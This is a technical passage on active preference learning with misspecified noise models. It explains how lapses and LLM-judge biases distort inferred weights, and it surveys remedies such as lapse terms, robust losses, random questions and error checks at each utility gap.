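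Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate this with the curve y = x². A model of the form y = βx² will find the right curve even if all the measurements come from one part of the range. A model of the form y = βx will fit that part tolerably and miss the rest. The choice of measurements affects how fast the learner reaches an answer, but it affects which answer the learner reaches only if the model is wrong.

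Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active learners use their model both to interpret answers and to decide what to ask next. This makes them especially vulnerable to wrong assumptions about noise.

### Random answers to easy questions

Suppose a person answers 10% of questions at random, whatever the gap, and otherwise follows the logistic choice model with β = 1. However easy the question, this person will be wrong about 5% of the time. The learner assumes pure logistic noise with β = 1. It is estimating a single weight, whose true value is 1, and all its questions have the same gap. With unlimited answers, it reaches these conclusions:

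| True gap in every question | Better option chosen, according to the learner's model | Better option actually chosen | Gap the learner infers | Weight the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 | 0.56 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95.0% | 2.94 | 0.29 |

The person is the same in every row, but the inferred weight falls from 0.90 to 0.29 as the questions get easier. No inferred gap can exceed 2.94, the gap at which the logistic choice model predicts 5% errors. This fits the guarantee Hong and colleagues proved for demonstrations, which depends on how wrong the model is in the situations the person actually faced. Here the logistic choice model is nearly right about close calls but badly wrong about easy questions.

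The mistake only changes the scale when there is one weight, but it changes what the robot does when there are two. Suppose the owner of the utensil-carrying arm gives a weight of 1 to each unit of distance from the stove and 5 to each unit of distance from people. If half of the questions offer one extra unit from the stove and the other half offer one extra unit from people, the learner infers weights of 0.89 and 2.82, a ratio of 3.2:1 instead of 5:1. The robot will then move one unit closer to a person to get four units farther from the stove, although its owner would lose 5 and gain only 4.

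The learner could have avoided this by asking about only 0.2 units of distance from people. Both kinds of question would then have a gap of 1, the learner would infer weights of 0.89 and 4.43, and their ratio would be right.

Random answers never change which option wins the majority, so a learner that treated every pair separately would still rank every pair correctly. Problems arise when it uses the answers to some questions to predict the answers to others. That may be why theoretical results can seem more reassuring. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that, when inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, the logistic type of model tolerates at least moderate errors, while a model that assumes perfect choices is highly sensitive to them. But their analysis assumes unlimited data and concerns observed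 behaviour rather than questions that a learner selects.

#### Too much confidence in each answer

The same mistake distorts the learner's confidence. Suppose the learner knows that two options differ by 5 but not which is better. It expects to gain 0.94 bits from asking but gains at most 0.69. After the answer, the learner shifts the odds by a factor of 148, when the right factor is 17. At a gap of 10, it shifts them by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 19. One wrong answer at that gap then cancels out ten correct answers at a gap of 1.

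Very easy questions are therefore risky because the learner treats a slip as strong evidence about the person's preferences. They are still worth asking, since even with the random answers the learner can gain 0.69 bits from a question with a gap of 5, compared with only 0.13 from one with a gap of 1.

Psychologists who study perception met this problem early. In *The psychometric function*, Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe an observer trying to detect a faint signal in six blocks of 50 trials. In the easiest block, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks and guesses wrong on the last one. The counterpart of β here is the slope, which measures how steeply accuracy rises with signal strength. Under the standard analysis, that one wrong answer out of 300 cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. An analysis that allows for occasional lapses puts it at 1.062.

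Wichmann and Hill then simulated observers who were wrong on 1% to 5% of even the easiest trials. Analyses that ignored these lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was worst when the experiment included trials on which an attentive observer would be right more than 95% of the time. Adding trials shrank the margin of error but not the bias, so with 960 trials the 95% confidence interval often excluded the true value. They still don't recommend avoiding easy trials, because these are also the most informative about the slope.

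### Biases that decide close calls

By contrast, random answers barely affect near ties, but a small consistent bias can decide them. That bias might be a preference for longer responses, as in the earlier example, or for whichever option is on the left.

Showing each option on a random side mostly solves this problem. Suppose that being on the left adds 0.5 to an option's apparent utility. When the two options' true utilities differ by 0.2, the person picks the better one 67% of the time if it is on the left and 43% of the time if it is on the right. The average is 54.7%, close to the 55% that the logistic choice model predicts.

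Randomising the sides does nothing about a bias that belongs to the option itself, such as a weakness for longer responses. In a random sample of questions, such biases can cancel out, because the longer response is sometimes better and sometimes worse in other ways. A learner that selects its questions can destroy this balance. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyse this for language models that judge responses in place of people. The distortion is

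average of (judge's choice probability − people's choice probability) × feature difference

where the average runs over the questions asked. If it isn't zero, a learner that treats the judge's answers as people's answers will generally end up with the wrong weights.

For example, suppose the first response is always more detailed by 1 unit. In half of all pairs it also has headings, and the judge picks it 10 percentage points more often than people would. In the other half it has no headings, and the judge picks it 10 points less often. The judge's average error over all pairs is zero. If the selection rule takes 80% of its questions from the pairs with headings, the average error becomes 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the learner will overestimate how much people like detail. Checking the judge against people on a random sample would not have revealed the problem.

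Lapses probably do the most harm early in learning, and small biases later. A learner that selects by information gain can ask easy questions while it knows little, and a lapse on one of them can mislead it. Later it asks mostly about near ties, where small biases increasingly influence what it learns.

### When random questions do better

If the model is wrong enough, choosing the most informative questions can be worse than choosing questions at random. Sloman and colleagues showed this first for curve-fitting. In 1,000 simulated experiments, a learner fitted a straight line to data from a gentle curve. Its final predictions were worse when it picked the most informative measurements than when it measured at random points. With a model that could represent the curve, both methods ended up equally accurate, but picking informative measurements reached that accuracy faster.

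They found the same pattern for preferences. Simulated people accepted or refused gambles in which they would either win one sum or lose another. The learner assumed *expected utility theory*, in which people weigh each outcome by its actual probability. The simulated people followed *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains. After 100 questions, a learner that chose questions by information gain predicted the answers to the full set of 200 gambles less well than one that chose at random. This disadvantage generally grew with the mismatch between the two theories. When the simulated people did follow expected utility theory, choosing by information gain worked better than choosing at random.

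In that experiment the learner had the wrong utility function, not the wrong noise. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), comes closer to the question of noise. They simulated people who chose between two options described by numerical features, and compared two forms of noise:

- In *response noise*, the person has fixed weights, and a random disturbance is added to the utility gap. Selection by information gain beat random questions even when this noise was large.
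- In *preference noise*, the weights themselves vary from one answer to the next. At almost every level of this noise, active selection did about as well as random questions.

If the weights vary, doubling all the differences between two options doubles both the utility gap and the noise, so the question gets no easier. A learner whose model treats questions with larger differences as easier will then misjudge which ones are informative.

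Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who decided by simple if-then rules, while the learner assumed they used a weighted sum of features. Active selection did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, when there were few features. When there were many, choosing questions by information gain was only marginally better than random selection after 30 questions.

In the worst case, a learner keeps asking nearly the same question. According to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review of the field, adaptive methods occasionally fail catastrophically in this way. A Bayesian learner tracks its uncertainty about the weights but not about whether the model itself is right, so the possibility that the model is wrong doesn't lead it to try different questions.

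#### A bias that fades

Adaptive questions can also distort estimates when the model is right. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and flips it again only if it came up heads. Half the time they get a single tail, a quarter of the time a head and a tail, and a quarter of the time two heads. The share of heads averages 37.5%, because the second flip happens only after a head, when it can lower the share but not raise it.

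In many perception experiments, each answer likewise determines the next stimulus. Simulations published in 2001 showed that this makes accuracy appear to rise more steeply than it does. After 100 trials, the typical slope estimate was still 10% to 20% too high, even though the analysis used the correct type of curve. Based on the simulations, one fix is to present each stimulus twice and use only the second answer to estimate the slope, but this doubles the number of trials.

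This bias, unlike the one from a wrong model, is a small-sample effect. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby, 2022) finds that the large-sample properties of the estimates hold under adaptive designs. But in a short preference questionnaire, a learner that simply picks the best-fitting weights may make people look more consistent than they are. Lapses make people look less consistent, but it would be unwise to count on the two errors cancelling.

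### Is there evidence from real preferences?

No published study seems to have collected people's answers to both selected and random questions and compared the weights inferred from each set under different noise models.

The closest study is by Du and colleagues, who used people's votes on Chatbot Arena as the standard and 17 language models as biased judges. Their method estimates both the judge's bias and people's preferences, and selects comparisons that help to tell them apart. If the detailed response always had headings, for example, the learner couldn't know whether the judge liked the detail or the headings. Compared with a rule that selected comparisons without accounting for the bias but used the same final analysis, their method reduced the loss from following the learned preferences by 29.1%. Since only the selection differed, this is good evidence that the choice of questions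 matters when answers are biased. But the biased answers came from language models, and people's biases may be smaller or of a different kind.

The other evidence from people is indirect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared clips of simulated robots and video games. The learner assumed that 10% of answers were random, on the grounds that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is far better. The system asked about pairs on which its reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this made the results worse. Ignoring lapses can't explain that failure, because the learner already allowed for random answers.

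Zhao and Jun found benefits from active selection with human labels, but they compared selection rules, not noise models. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days, including six that were repeated every day. On some of the repeated questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, and answers seemed to vary more on questions that people found difficult. Many participants' weights also shifted from day to day, which is closer to preference noise than to the logistic choice model.

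The arithmetic of the lapse example is sound. It is less clear how much harm assuming the wrong noise shape does in practice, because nobody has measured that shape well for the long, complicated comparisons used to train language models.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add lapses to the noise model:

P(better option) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−βg))

where λ is the share of random answers. With λ = 10%, the learner in the example would infer the right weights from any of the questions. The selection rule should use the same formula, or it will still overrate easy questions.

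The drawback is that λ must also be estimated. Wichmann and Hill let the error rate on the easiest trials vary between 0 and 6%, which corresponds to a λ of up to 12%. This nearly eliminated the bias with 480 or more trials, but made the slope estimates less precise when the experiment included many easy trials. Fixing the rate in advance worked only if the guess was within about one percentage point of the truth, and the fitted rates for a single observer ranged from 0 to 5%. Few people will answer 480 questions for a robot, so a designer may have to pool answers from many users to estimate λ.

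Besides allowing for lapses, a designer can depart from the logistic curve by letting the error rate depend on the difficulty of the comparison, for instance by lowering β when a pair involves a large tradeoff. This requires enough data to measure how errors vary with difficulty, and survey researchers have found that assuming the wrong pattern creates problems of its own.

#### Limiting the damage without knowing the cause

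Some remedies don't require the designer to know what is wrong with the model. One is a *robust loss*, which limits how much a single surprising answer can affect the fit. Suppose half of the questions in the lapse example have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 5. The usual fit, which maximises the probability of the answers, gives a weight of 0.61. Minimising the squared difference between each answer (1 or 0) and its predicted probability gives 0.81, closer to the true value of 1. But if people do follow the logistic choice model, the squared-difference fit needs more answers to estimate the weight as precisely. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies a related idea to both choosing questions and interpreting the answers.

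Sloman and colleagues suggest assuming more noise than there is. In their curve-fitting simulations, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise eliminated the disadvantage of adaptive measurements. Nearly all of the benefit remained when they kept the original measurements and changed only the analysis. With the same data, a linear regression gives almost the same line whatever noise it assumes, so the gain probably came from making predictions less confident rather than more accurate. That helps a learner that needs reliable uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't correct a 3.2:1 ratio that should be 5:1. Assuming more noise also gives each answer less weight, so the learner needs more answers.

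Another precaution is to draw some questions at random from the situations in which the system will be used. If a random question provides half as much information as a selected one, making a fifth of the questions random reduces the total information by 10%. This doesn't remove the bias by itself, since the selected questions still have the most influence on the fit. The designer can give more weight to the kinds of question that selection has made too rare, but then a few answers may account for most of the total weight.

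Tang and colleagues build representativeness into the selection rule, which multiplies information gain by two factors. One reflects how well the questions asked so far match the situations of interest, and the other reflects whether a question is likely to offset the model's errors. For example, suppose even the best straight line is 5 points too high in one place. If the learner's line is 5 points above the best one there, it is wrong by 10, but if it is 5 points below, the errors cancel.

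The full rule predicted best in all three of Tang and colleagues' misspecified simulations, which involved fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and timing blood samples. In two of these, its questions were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness can't fully explain its better predictions. The rule has several settings to tune, and they did not test it on preferences.

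#### Checking the errors at each gap

A designer can find out whether the shape is wrong by comparing predicted and observed errors at several gaps. With the 10% of random answers, they would look like this:

| Utility gap | Errors predicted by the logistic choice model | Errors observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% |

The check needs questions at a spread of difficulty levels, including some that reveal little about the person's preferences. Near ties alone would never expose the problem, while easy questions alone would expose the lapses but miss a bias towards longer responses. The check also needs more than an average over all questions. Wichmann and Hill warn that a model can be wrong even when a summary of its overall fit looks acceptable, so they also examine the pattern of the errors and look for single answers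 with too much influence.

The learner doesn't know the true gaps, and weights fitted to a set of answers will partly hide the mismatch in those answers, so the check should use answers that the learner did not train on. The learner can also repeat easy questions, which doesn't require knowing the gap exactly. When asked the same question twice at a gap of 5, someone who follows the logistic choice model gives two different answers about 1% of the time, compared with 11% for someone who answers 10% of questions at random.

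Designers can try these checks on simulated people first. *B-Pref* (2021), for example, includes scripted teachers that reverse a fixed share of their answers, and reversing 5% of them is equivalent to answering 10% at random. It also includes teachers that give more weight to the end of a clip, a bias that no lapse term can represent.

If errors are too frequent at every gap, the utility function may be wrong rather than the noise model. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared two reward models on simulated users. The one that used a weighted sum stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, but the more flexible one kept improving. Flexible models are harder to interpret, though, and Sloman and colleagues suggest using them to find out what a simpler model is missing, then revising the simpler model.

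A designer who discovers after collecting the answers that the noise model was wrong can still use them. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* explains that a Bayesian analysis with the right model remains valid even if the questions were chosen using a wrong one. In the lapse example, refitting the same answers with λ = 10% would restore the 5:1 ratio. But if the wrong model led the learner to ask only about near ties, the answers contain almost no information about lapses, and the designer will have to ask some easy questions to estimate the lapse rate.
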